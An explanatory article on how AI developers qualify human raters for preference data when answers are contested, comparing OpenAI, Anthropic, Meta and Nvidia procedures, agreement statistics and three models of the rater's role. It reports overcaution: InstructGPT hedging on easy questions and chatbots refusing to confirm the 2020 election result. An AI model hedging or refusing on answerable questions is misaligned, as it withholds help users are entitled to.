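# How to qualify human raters for AI preference data when the correct answer is contested

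## What do human raters do, and what does it mean to qualify them?

Human raters are people whom AI developers pay or recruit to judge AI outputs. Most often, a rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, called preference data, and use them to train a system to produce more of what raters liked. Researchers also call raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers.

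Developers use human raters because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, but no comparable check exists for whether an explanation is clear. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert says developers turn to preferences "when there is no right answer". That is in tension with the practice of testing raters before hiring them, since a test normally needs right answers. Lambert's claim is also only partly true, because many of the answers raters compare contain clear factual errors.

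### From a prompt to a trained system

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why raters disagree, reproduces two answers to a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. A rater reads the request, both answers and any instructions the developer has written, then picks one.

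Developers have to decide how raters record their preferences. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models, which has no tie and so forces a rater who finds the two necklace answers equally good to favor one. Almost every developer then reduces the rating to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer.

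*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, is the standard account of what happens next. The researchers started with GPT-3, which could continue text but often ignored instructions, and trained it on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by hired raters. Raters then ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they had the language model answer prompts from another set of 31,000, scored each answer with the reward model, and adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

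No human reads the answers in that last stage. The rater's choice about necklaces has slightly changed the reward model, which then scores answers to thousands of requests that no rater saw. A rater's habits, good or bad, can therefore affect the scores of many answers the rater never read.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, and that some developers have an AI model make some of the comparisons. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure.) But developers still use human raters. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the company's sources of data.

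### What the reward gap records

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers, and d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The chance that a rater prefers A is then a logistic function of the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

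The probability P that a rater will prefer A depends only on the gap d. It is 50 percent when d is 0 and about 88 percent when d is 2. Solving for d gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer A.

Suppose ten raters see the necklace pair and seven prefer the short answer. If the reward model fits this pair exactly, P is 0.7 and the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Two different kinds of group could produce these numbers, and the formula is the same for both. In one, each rater would pick the short answer seven times out of ten. In the other, seven raters firmly prefer the short answer and three firmly prefer the long one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the second case, in which a given rater always makes the same choice between the same two answers and the only randomness is in which rater the developer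 draws from the population.

The difference matters to users. If everyone wavers, a system that always gives short answers disappoints nobody very much, but if three in ten firmly want detail, it fails the same people every time. A developer could tell wavering raters from firm ones by showing each rater the same pair twice. Wavering raters would repeat their choice only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while firm raters would always repeat theirs. But repeat questions cost money, and most InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each for that reason.

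Developers who collect several marks per pair often keep only the majority's choice, which discards the seven-to-three ratio. The pair enters training as a plain win for the short answer, and nothing in that record stops the score gap from growing well past 0.85. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on two public datasets and found similar score gaps on pairs where raters agreed and pairs where they split, even when training used every individual mark instead of the majority's choice. They also built reward models that return a spread of scores instead of a single number. These were better at telling split pairs from agreed ones, so developers can reduce the problem by changing the usual method.

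### When the rater needs help

All of this assumes that the rater can tell which answer is better by reading, which gets harder as systems take on work beyond the rater's own knowledge. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise such work. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes it as a search for training methods that use AI's own growing abilities to keep human feedback accurate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the systems are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali looks better until the Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The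 Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and Bali looks better again. The judge needed no prior knowledge of passport services. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

Debate still needs competent people because the judge's verdict becomes the reward in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe, lists sufficiently reliable human input among its key assumptions. That assumption can be hard to meet. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but the judges were still wrong about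 two times in five.

### Where developers qualify raters

To qualify a rater is to decide that this person's choices may enter the data. A developer can make that decision at several points:

- At recruitment, the developer chooses where to look and whom to consider, for instance speakers of a certain language or people with a nursing licence. OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company.
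- In an entry test, candidates judge sample items and the developer scores them, usually against reference answers that its own staff or outside experts have fixed in advance (often called gold labels). OpenAI's test looked, among other things, at how well candidates recognised potentially harmful outputs.
- Hidden reference questions do the same job after hiring. The developer slips items with known answers into the ordinary work, so that raters cannot save their care for the test.
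- Continued monitoring covers the rest of a rater's working life: how often they agree with colleagues, how fast they click, what a supervisor finds on rereading a sample.
- Removal ends it. The developer drops a rater whose work looks poor and may delete the marks already collected.

Hidden questions and most entry tests need an answer key. A developer can monitor raters without one by comparing them with each other, but then the majority's answers serve as the key. A rater who often disagrees with the majority may be careless, or may be the only person in the pool who knows the subject. Statistical methods can estimate skill from patterns of agreement, but they rely on assumptions of their own. One of the basic decisions Coyne lists for any such project is whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected responses. Removing them will raise agreement among the remaining raters, whether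 those removed were bad at the work or merely judged differently.

### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is easy to confuse with validity. Ratings are reliable when raters agree with one another or with their own earlier ratings, and valid when raters are judging the right thing. Developers report reliability far more readily, because measuring it takes only a second set of ratings, whereas checking validity takes some independent evidence of what the right judgment would have been.

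The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which raters agree. The screened raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same vendors without a screening test, and that group agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The agreement rate does not measure what the screening was for, so this difference is not a good reason to conclude that screening made raters worse.

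Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that people agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers. Both choose answer A on 60 pairs and both choose B on 20. On 10 pairs only the first rater chooses A, and on the other 10 only the second does. They agree on 80 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater chooses A on 70 pairs and B on 30. Two raters choosing at random in those proportions would both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa measures how far the raters got from chance agreement to perfect agreement, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or roughly half (0.52).

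Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat a near miss as less serious than a flat contradiction. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On the same 100 pairs, it is about 0.53.

Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two raters who always choose the longer answer without reading either will score a perfect 1, and two raters who share a false belief about a medicine will agree about it every time. Conscientious raters can also agree on poor judgments. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that too many unpredictable factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had instructed raters to reward humility about what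 one knows. If they are right, the raters followed the instructions faithfully, and the reward model learned to favor hedging even on easy questions, where nobody wanted it.

A low kappa doesn't show that raters are careless either, partly because kappa can fall for any raters when most pairs in a batch favor the same option. Suppose the two raters again agree on 80 pairs out of 100, but this time both chose A on all 80, and the other 20 are split as before. Each has now chosen A on 90 pairs, so chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11, although they agreed exactly as often.

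Raters also disagree because people want different things. On the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.268 and 0.389. In the samples of split pairs they read, most disagreements were about things like length, layout, technical depth or an ambiguous request. They use the necklace pair to illustrate a dispute about length. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 percent of the disagreements they classified in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. That is enough to make checking worthwhile, but a developer who treated every disagreement as a mistake would usually be wrong. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong check altogether when raters are supposed to reflect the range of views in a population.

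### Two questions, one test

A test might mix two kinds of item. In one, a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. One answer gives 4 grams, the limit on British package leaflets, and the other gives 8. The developer can write a reference answer, and any pharmacist can check it. A rater who picked 8 grams would presumably change their answer after seeing the leaflet. If raters disagree about this pair, some of them are wrong, and keeping those raters away from medical questions protects users.

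In the other kind of item, a user asks a chatbot whether eating meat is wrong. One answer argues for a side, and the other sets out the main positions without choosing. Two raters may read both with equal care, accept the same facts, and still prefer different answers. One thinks an adult who asks a direct question should get a direct reply, and the other thinks a company's product should not press moral views on millions of people. The developer can write a key for this item too, but the key records the developer's policy. A candidate whose answer doesn't match the key has shown only that they disagree with the policy or didn't know it.

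Suppose the test has 20 dose items and 20 moral items, with a pass mark of 70 percent. A candidate who gets every dose right but rejects the developer's policy on every moral item scores 20 out of 40 and fails. A candidate who agrees with the policy but answers the dose items by flipping a coin can expect about 30 out of 40, and would probably pass and go on to rate medical answers.

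## How have AI developers chosen their raters?

Meta used a test similar to the mixed one just described. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the language models of that name, candidates answered 42 questions, some about sensitive topics and some about ranking answers, and had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own procedures a year earlier, OpenAI in the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues and Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

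| Source | What the developer checked | Against whose answers | Pass mark | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Flagging sensitive text, ranking outputs, answering sensitive prompts, self-reported knowledge of cultural groups | OpenAI's researchers | About 75 percent agreement and 6 out of 7 for writing, applied loosely | Some users' prompts were sensitive |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Quality and variety of the raters' conversations with the model | No key; the researchers' impressions | None | Good writers would probably judge well, and writing is easier to check |
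| *Llama 2* | Language skills, sensitive topics, grading and ranking answers | Meta's criteria and its team members' preferences | 80 percent on one test, more than 26 of 31 on another | Raters had to handle several kinds of task |

### OpenAI looked for agreement with its researchers

OpenAI had previously hired raters to compare summaries. InstructGPT's raters would see whatever users had typed, including some upsetting material, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice it and respond well. They checked four things:

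- Candidates flagged sensitive prompts and outputs, meaning anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. The researchers had labeled the same items themselves and measured agreement.
- Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
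- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it used this question to assemble a team with broad coverage.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on flagging and on rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They made the final choice by judgment.

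Candidates did better on three of the four checks if they judged or wrote as the researchers would. The researchers used the other check, a question about cultural groups, to look for knowledge they might lack themselves, and they took candidates at their word.

Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. A typical researcher tested against a colleague's answers on that task would have fallen just short of the 75 percent mark. The comparison is rough because summaries are a different task, but it suggests that a careful candidate could miss the mark.

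The right ranking also depended on OpenAI's policy at the time. For the training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If a user asked for something mildly dangerous, an output that helped would rank higher than one that declined under the training instructions, but probably lower under the evaluation instructions.

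Ouyang and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on whether their choice of raters mattered. In the first, the separate group they had hired without a screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters. This supports the claim that InstructGPT was better, but it is a weak test of screening because the largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, a gap that most attentive readers would notice. The raters had also marked only about 7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive, so even a large difference between the groups on those prompts would barely have changed the overall result.

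In the second experiment, the researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of choices by the group left out and 72.4 percent by raters whose choices they had been trained on. OpenAI's raters therefore had fairly similar tastes. This could be because most people share those tastes, or because OpenAI had selected people who agreed with the same researchers.

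OpenAI acknowledged in its public summary that selecting raters for their aptitude with sensitive prompts did not guarantee that their preferences would match those of any broader group. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

### Anthropic judged raters by their writing

Anthropic's researchers chose not to filter raters by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would be better judges of its answers. Writing was also easier for the researchers to assess.

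The researchers began with workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. About 20 of these workers had produced roughly 80 percent of the data, so the researchers read their conversations and listed the ones to keep. They banned a few others for very poor work and vetted freelancers from Upwork similarly lightly. Raters used their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make their dataset as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. However, 20 people is a small number for that purpose, and people chosen for their writing may be less varied than the population.

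Afterwards the researchers compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 examples and found agreement of about 63 percent, which they called poor. If each side chose the first and second answers equally often, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26.

Some of those disagreements were probably mistakes by the raters. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Anyone can check a link in seconds, and a few hidden reference questions would have exposed the habit. Other disagreements presumably arose because Anthropic had invited raters to use their own idea of helpfulness, and theirs differed from the researchers'. The 63 percent figure does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

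Anthropic's approach still had some success. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained on this data picked the better answer 86 percent of the time in a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group had reported an average human score of 75 percent on the same set. The model may have scored higher because raters' individual mistakes tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

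Combining many raters' judgments does not remove the effect of habits they share. In its three most confident errors on that set, the model preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst error, the misleading answer was an account of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors. The raters' neglect of fact-checking is only one possible cause, because Anthropic's researchers wrote that example and it was unlike the model's training data.

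### Meta tested for its position on sensitive topics

Meta's assessment for Llama 2 had four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second was a 42-question test that also included two written answers that had to score 4 out of 5. The third asked candidates to grade and rank answers in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already completed. Candidates passed if they matched the team on more than 26 questions, or at least 87 percent, which is well above OpenAI's cutoff. In the fourth, candidates wrote responses to at least six of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4.

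As with the mixed test, a candidate could fail the 42-question test just by disagreeing with Meta on sensitive topics, if those made up more than a fifth of the questions. Meta could defend this if it wanted raters who would apply its policy. Coyne takes any test that checks candidates' answers against the designers' own as a sign that raters are there to extend the designers' judgment.

Developers can also respond to disagreement by changing the task. In *BeaverTails* (2023), 70 full-time workers judged whether answers were harmful. The researchers and the workers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer counted as harmful, and about how an assistant should approach topics such as gun control and marijuana legalisation. The researchers decided their criteria had been too simple and revised them, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15 percent. The researchers accepted a batch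 only when agreement on the inspected items reached 90 percent.

Revising the question was fairer to the workers than dismissing them, since some of the disagreement evidently came from its poor framing. But a revision can raise agreement either by making the question clearer or by telling raters which side to take on gun control, and a higher agreement rate doesn't show which happened.

### High agreement did not establish correctness

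Few projects have followed raters from an entry test to later work and then compared them with experts. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) did this with raters of machine-written summaries in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent.

After some training, each worker read three articles, each with one summary. The worker answered yes or no on six qualities of each summary, including whether it was grammatical, was faithful to the article and captured the most important information. The researchers compared these 18 judgments with their own. One article also contained an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which caught workers who were not reading.

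Sixty-two workers failed that attention check. Another 112 passed it but made more than one mistake when compared with the researchers' ratings. Only 26 qualified, eight of them with no mistakes. The standard was strict: a worker who matched the researchers on nine judgments in ten, on average, would have had a slightly less than even chance of passing. It was also strict on contestable matters, since the researchers describe importance as the most subjective of the six qualities.

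The 26 workers then took an endurance test of ten tasks, each lasting about five minutes. In each task, they scored four summaries for importance on a ten-point scale. Everyone who finished passed, and 12 did. One of the 12 submitted most of the tasks in less time than it takes to read the articles. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 per qualified worker.

The selected workers agreed with each other far more than other workers did. When workers scored how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534 among the eight selected workers who completed the task, and 0.080 among workers who had not gone through the selection. In the earlier endurance test, some pairs of selected workers reached a kappa of 0.55, while no pair among three researchers who did the same tasks scored higher than 0.268.

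Zhang, Mille and colleagues then took 50 questions from the further task and compared the selected workers' scores with the median score of a group of experts. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank items in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have matched the experts quite well or not at all. The experts did not fully agree with one another, with an alpha of 0.52. The study therefore gives no evidence that a strict entry test and high agreement had made the workers right, though it does not prove they were wrong.

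### The move to specialists

More recent projects have relied more on credentials, as Nvidia's preference datasets show. *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 raters in the United States, who worked through Scale AI and followed written guidelines with examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a degree in a relevant subject, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. General questions, which made up 46 percent of the data, had no such requirement.

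Wang and colleagues argue that raters need deep expertise because people now give AI systems harder work. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, even though these companies had the strongest models and could have used them instead. This is decent evidence that the companies thought specialists were worth paying for. It doesn't establish whether a degree makes someone a better rater, and the HelpSteer3 data provides only limited evidence on that question.

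Agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 over the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute this to strict recruitment, quality control and their filtering of the results. But kappa was nearly the same for science (0.894), code (0.897) and the general questions (0.896), so the credential made no visible difference to agreement.

The filtering probably explains much of the high figure. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three marks that were closest together and discarded the rest. They dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Suppose five raters judge the two answers about eating meat and give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The rule keeps the first three marks, which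 average −1.67 and round to −2. It discards the other two marks but doesn't remove those raters from the project. The published preference is then a clear win for the first answer, although two of the five raters firmly preferred the second.

Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, a standard benchmark, about ten points higher than earlier reward models. This gain, too, is hard to attribute to specialists, because the dataset was more than four times the size of its predecessor and covered more varied and demanding tasks.

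HelpSteer3 also excluded many of the questions where a rater's qualifications matter most. Its guidelines required raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, as well as requests for unsafe content, so even a pharmacist would have had to skip the paracetamol question. The guidelines did handle some gaps in expertise sensibly, by requiring raters outside the code group to skip anything that needed real programming knowledge.

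Other recent projects have only partly moved to specialists. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, gave candidate raters tasks such as correcting flawed answers, followed by a pilot round on 100 samples with reference answers. It reserved controversial, toxic and adversarial prompts for raters affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. This was partly to avoid exposing other raters to distressing material, but it also meant that a small group from one institution decided how the models should handle the topics on which Poles disagree most.

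*PrivacyAlign* (2026), by contrast, still used a general crowd, recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. The raters judged whether an AI agent had leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant. They saw guidelines and one practice example before starting, but most quality control came later. The researchers collected extra judgments when raters split without a clear majority, reviewed raters whose work had been flagged many times, and deleted everything submitted by those they confirmed as poor. A general crowd is a reasonable choice for privacy because no degree makes someone an authority on what ordinary people would mind sharing.

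### Passing the test with a chatbot

Most of these procedures assume that candidates do the work themselves. The best available evidence of how much a chatbot could help them comes from Zhang, Mille and colleagues, who gave three OpenAI models, now several generations old, the same 50 questions they used to compare their workers with experts. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT each had a correlation of 0.73 with the experts, and GPT-4 had 0.83, compared with 0.03 for the selected workers. The intervals were also wide here (0.41 to 0.96 for GPT-4), but a worker who pasted the questions into GPT-4 would probably have looked more expert than the people who had passed two rounds of selection.

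This result comes from one task, and it shows how much a chatbot could help a candidate, not how many candidates use one. Still, it should lower confidence in any unsupervised test taken at home. Questions with checkable answers, such as the paracetamol dose, are the fairest but also among the easiest to answer with a chatbot. Writing tests have become even less reliable. When Anthropic picked raters for their prose in 2022, good prose was at least evidence of some effort and ability, but a candidate can now use a chatbot to produce it without reading the prompt.

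Developers have tried several ways to keep raters from relying on AI. Wang and colleagues let raters check facts with a search engine but banned AI tools, and required a short written justification for every choice. *PrivacyAlign* also required a written explanation, and showed raters an AI-generated comparison of the two responses only after they had submitted their first judgments. This order keeps the comparison from swaying a rater's first answer, but raters can still consult another chatbot and use it to write the explanation. Degrees and work records are harder to fake with a chatbot, but they show what a rater knows, and a qualified rater who is paid by the task has the same reason as anyone else to use a chatbot instead of reading the responses.

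### What developers leave unpublished

Outsiders know less about the largest developers' current methods than about their methods in 2022. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, covering releases up to GPT-5. He used ten questions, including how each developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. He found that developers were mostly open about the format of the task, such as whether raters compared answers or edited them, but gave limited detail on how they selected and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. They also disclosed less in recent documents than in older ones.

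Chalkidis notes that developers increasingly train on feedback from AI models, which leaves less human work to describe and may explain part of the decline. But he also worries that saying nothing about human feedback hides the people who still provide it.

Meta published the pass marks for its qualification tests, and candidates had to agree with its criteria at least 80 percent of the time to pass the second test. The most useful missing documents for judging the test are the questions, the answer key and a breakdown of who failed on what. Without separate scores for the sensitive-topic questions, readers can't tell whether the test mostly excluded people who misread answers or people who disagreed with Meta about politics.

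## Do raters speak for the developer, for the facts or for the public?

Meta's test on sensitive topics made sense if the company wanted raters to apply its policy, but it biased the sample if the company wanted to learn what the public thinks. Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear which they want. He describes three roles a rater could have, called extension, evidence and authority, and each leads to different rules for hiring, instructing and checking raters.

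### Extension: standing in for the developer

A developer's staff can judge a few hundred answers themselves but need tens of thousands judged. When raters act as an extension of the staff, they judge the rest as the staff would have. If the company's policy is not to take sides, a rater in this role should pick the balanced answer to a direct question about eating meat, even if they think it deserves a direct reply.

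When raters speak for the developer, the best rater is whoever best predicts the developer's choices, so the entry test should compare candidates' answers with the developer's own. Instructions should point to the policy, as in Coyne's example, "Which best fits company policy?" A rater who keeps departing from the developer's answers is failing at the job, and the developer can retrain or remove that person, or overrule any single judgment, without first showing that its own answers are correct. It also doesn't matter in this role that raters are unrepresentative of the public. Coyne would expect them to resemble the developer's staff.

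He treats InstructGPT, which set a cutoff for raters' agreement with researchers, as a leading example. Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. But they also list other influences: the raters, the customers whose prompts supplied the training data, and a customer waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. They say they are not claiming that researchers, raters or customers are the right source of preferences. They describe who influenced the system but do not tell raters whose judgment to use.

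### Evidence: telling the developer something it doesn't know

When raters' judgments serve as evidence, they give the developer a reason to change its mind. A pharmacist who rejects the 8-gram paracetamol answer knows something the developer may not, so ignoring her would be irrational. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's views, and the two call for almost opposite ways of hiring raters.

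Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, shows why questions of fact call for expertise. Suppose raters judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time. A majority of three is then right 64.8 percent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, the figures are 35.2 percent and about 2 percent. Adding raters who are right less than half the time makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so a developer needs to find raters who know the subject before it adds more. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) adds that real voters almost never meet the theorem's assumptions in their simple form, though weaker versions exist. For example, raters are not independent if they all look up a drug dose on the same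 mistaken website.

For raters who speak for the facts, Coyne's example of an instruction is "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" An entry test can still use reference answers if they come from an outside source, such as a medicine leaflet, and not from the developer's opinion. A rater's dissent is a reason to look again, and removing the rater makes sense only once the outside source shows that they are repeatedly wrong. Expertise can also come from experience. Coyne notes that people in a particular social position may foresee harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to want varied raters even on questions with right answers.

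Now suppose a developer wants to know how many people in a country find a song lyric offensive, and the true share is 30 percent. A random sample of 1,000 people will usually come within about three points of that, but ten linguists will do so only if they are good at guessing what other people think. Members of the sample need no special knowledge, because the developer is counting their own reactions. If it removes raters for disagreeing with the majority, it removes the people who find the lyric offensive, and its estimate falls towards zero. It should therefore keep the split rather than only the majority answer, and should not treat high agreement as a sign of quality. It can still remove people who didn't read the lyric.

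Coyne suggests asking "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" That question suits a rater hired to judge public opinion, but in a representative sample it is safer to ask people for their own view, since they can misjudge what others think. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India gave their own opinions instead of following a rubric. However, they were recruited through a data-labelling platform, and covering five countries does not by itself produce a random sample of any of them.

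### Authority: deciding

Coyne compares raters who have the authority to settle a question to a small legislature, whose decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it is mistaken. For raters to have this authority, he says, they must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must have agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by their decision.

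When raters speak for the public, the instructions should make clear what their choice will do, for instance by asking, "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" These raters should not be judged by reference answers or agreement statistics, because, like a legislature, they can be divided and still do their job. Removing members for dissent would destroy the group's only claim to authority. Coyne thinks that even majority rule, the obvious way to count votes, needs a moral argument, especially if the same minority might lose every time.

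### What goes wrong when the roles mix

A developer can't combine authority with extension, since it can't both defer to an independent group and select that group for agreeing with it. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because matching the developer's opinion is a different goal from finding the truth. The exception is a developer that mainly wants to get the facts right, which should hire for knowledge under either model. Authority and evidence fit together best. Coyne compares this combination to a jury, an analogy borrowed from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how the court picks jurors.

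He names three ways in which confusion about roles damages a project:

- Self-defeat is when parts of the project work against each other. Anthropic's researchers let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, but also ran a Slack channel where they discussed hard cases with them, which diluted the independent judgment they were paying for. Coyne considers this a minor case and perhaps a practical necessity.
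- Fragmentation is when raters answer different questions because nobody told them whose standard to use. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater might ask what OpenAI would call harmful, another what really causes harm, and a third what most people would object to.
- Misattribution is when a developer describes its raters as having a role they didn't have. Suppose a company hires only people who pass a test on its own policy, then announces that the public chose its chatbot's neutrality on eating meat. If the policy turns out badly, the blame seems to fall partly on the public. Coyne finds this failure especially troubling.

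Raters can also disagree after agreeing on whose standard to use. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that a rater must still decide which principle takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI ranked helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness, which addresses that problem but leaves open who decides what counts as harmless. Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters so often disagree, which is plausible but untested. He asks for experiments on how instructions change raters' answers.

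He proposes splitting the work into separate dimensions and giving each one its own raters, instructions and checks. Judging medication doses calls for evidence about facts, while judging offensive language calls for evidence about a community's views. He mostly leaves tone to extension, where raters speak for the developer, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. The 40-item test with paracetamol and moral questions would become two tests, and a candidate could pass one and fail the other.

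If one answer is more accurate and the other less offensive, the developer still has to decide how much each quality counts when combining the results. Coyne replies that any single reward score already contains such a weighting, usually unstated, and that developers can ask which role should settle it. That is fair, but people can then disagree about which role that should be, so the dispute remains unresolved.

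### Who won in 2020, and should a chatbot say so?

Coyne's hardest example is whether an AI system should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He assigns this decision to authority, even though he accepts that there is a fact about who won. The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft rightly lack confidence in their AI chatbots* describes how, in June 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini would not confirm that Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump. Google said that Gemini avoided election results worldwide. In a September 2024 test published on a San Diego State University website, Copilot was asked whether Trump's opponents had stolen the election. It replied that audits, recounts and court cases had confirmed Biden's win. The evidence about the result had not changed since June, so something else must have caused the earlier refusal.

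Who won the 2020 election is a question of evidence, so a representative panel can no more settle it than it can settle the safe dose of paracetamol. If most of the panel named Trump, the developer would learn only what the panel believes. A rater who marks "Trump won" as accurate has made a factual error, and the developer has good reason not to let that person check election facts.

Whether the chatbot should answer is a different question, and people who agree that Biden won can disagree about it. One may think that a simple question should get a direct answer, and that silence implies doubt about the result. Another may prefer a rule that covers every election, because chatbots have spread false information about them and a company can't check each case. Coyne's case for authority is much stronger on this question. The person who believes Trump won can be unqualified to check the result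 but fully qualified to help decide whether the chatbot should mention it, and should keep a seat on the panel because a panel without such people would not represent the country.

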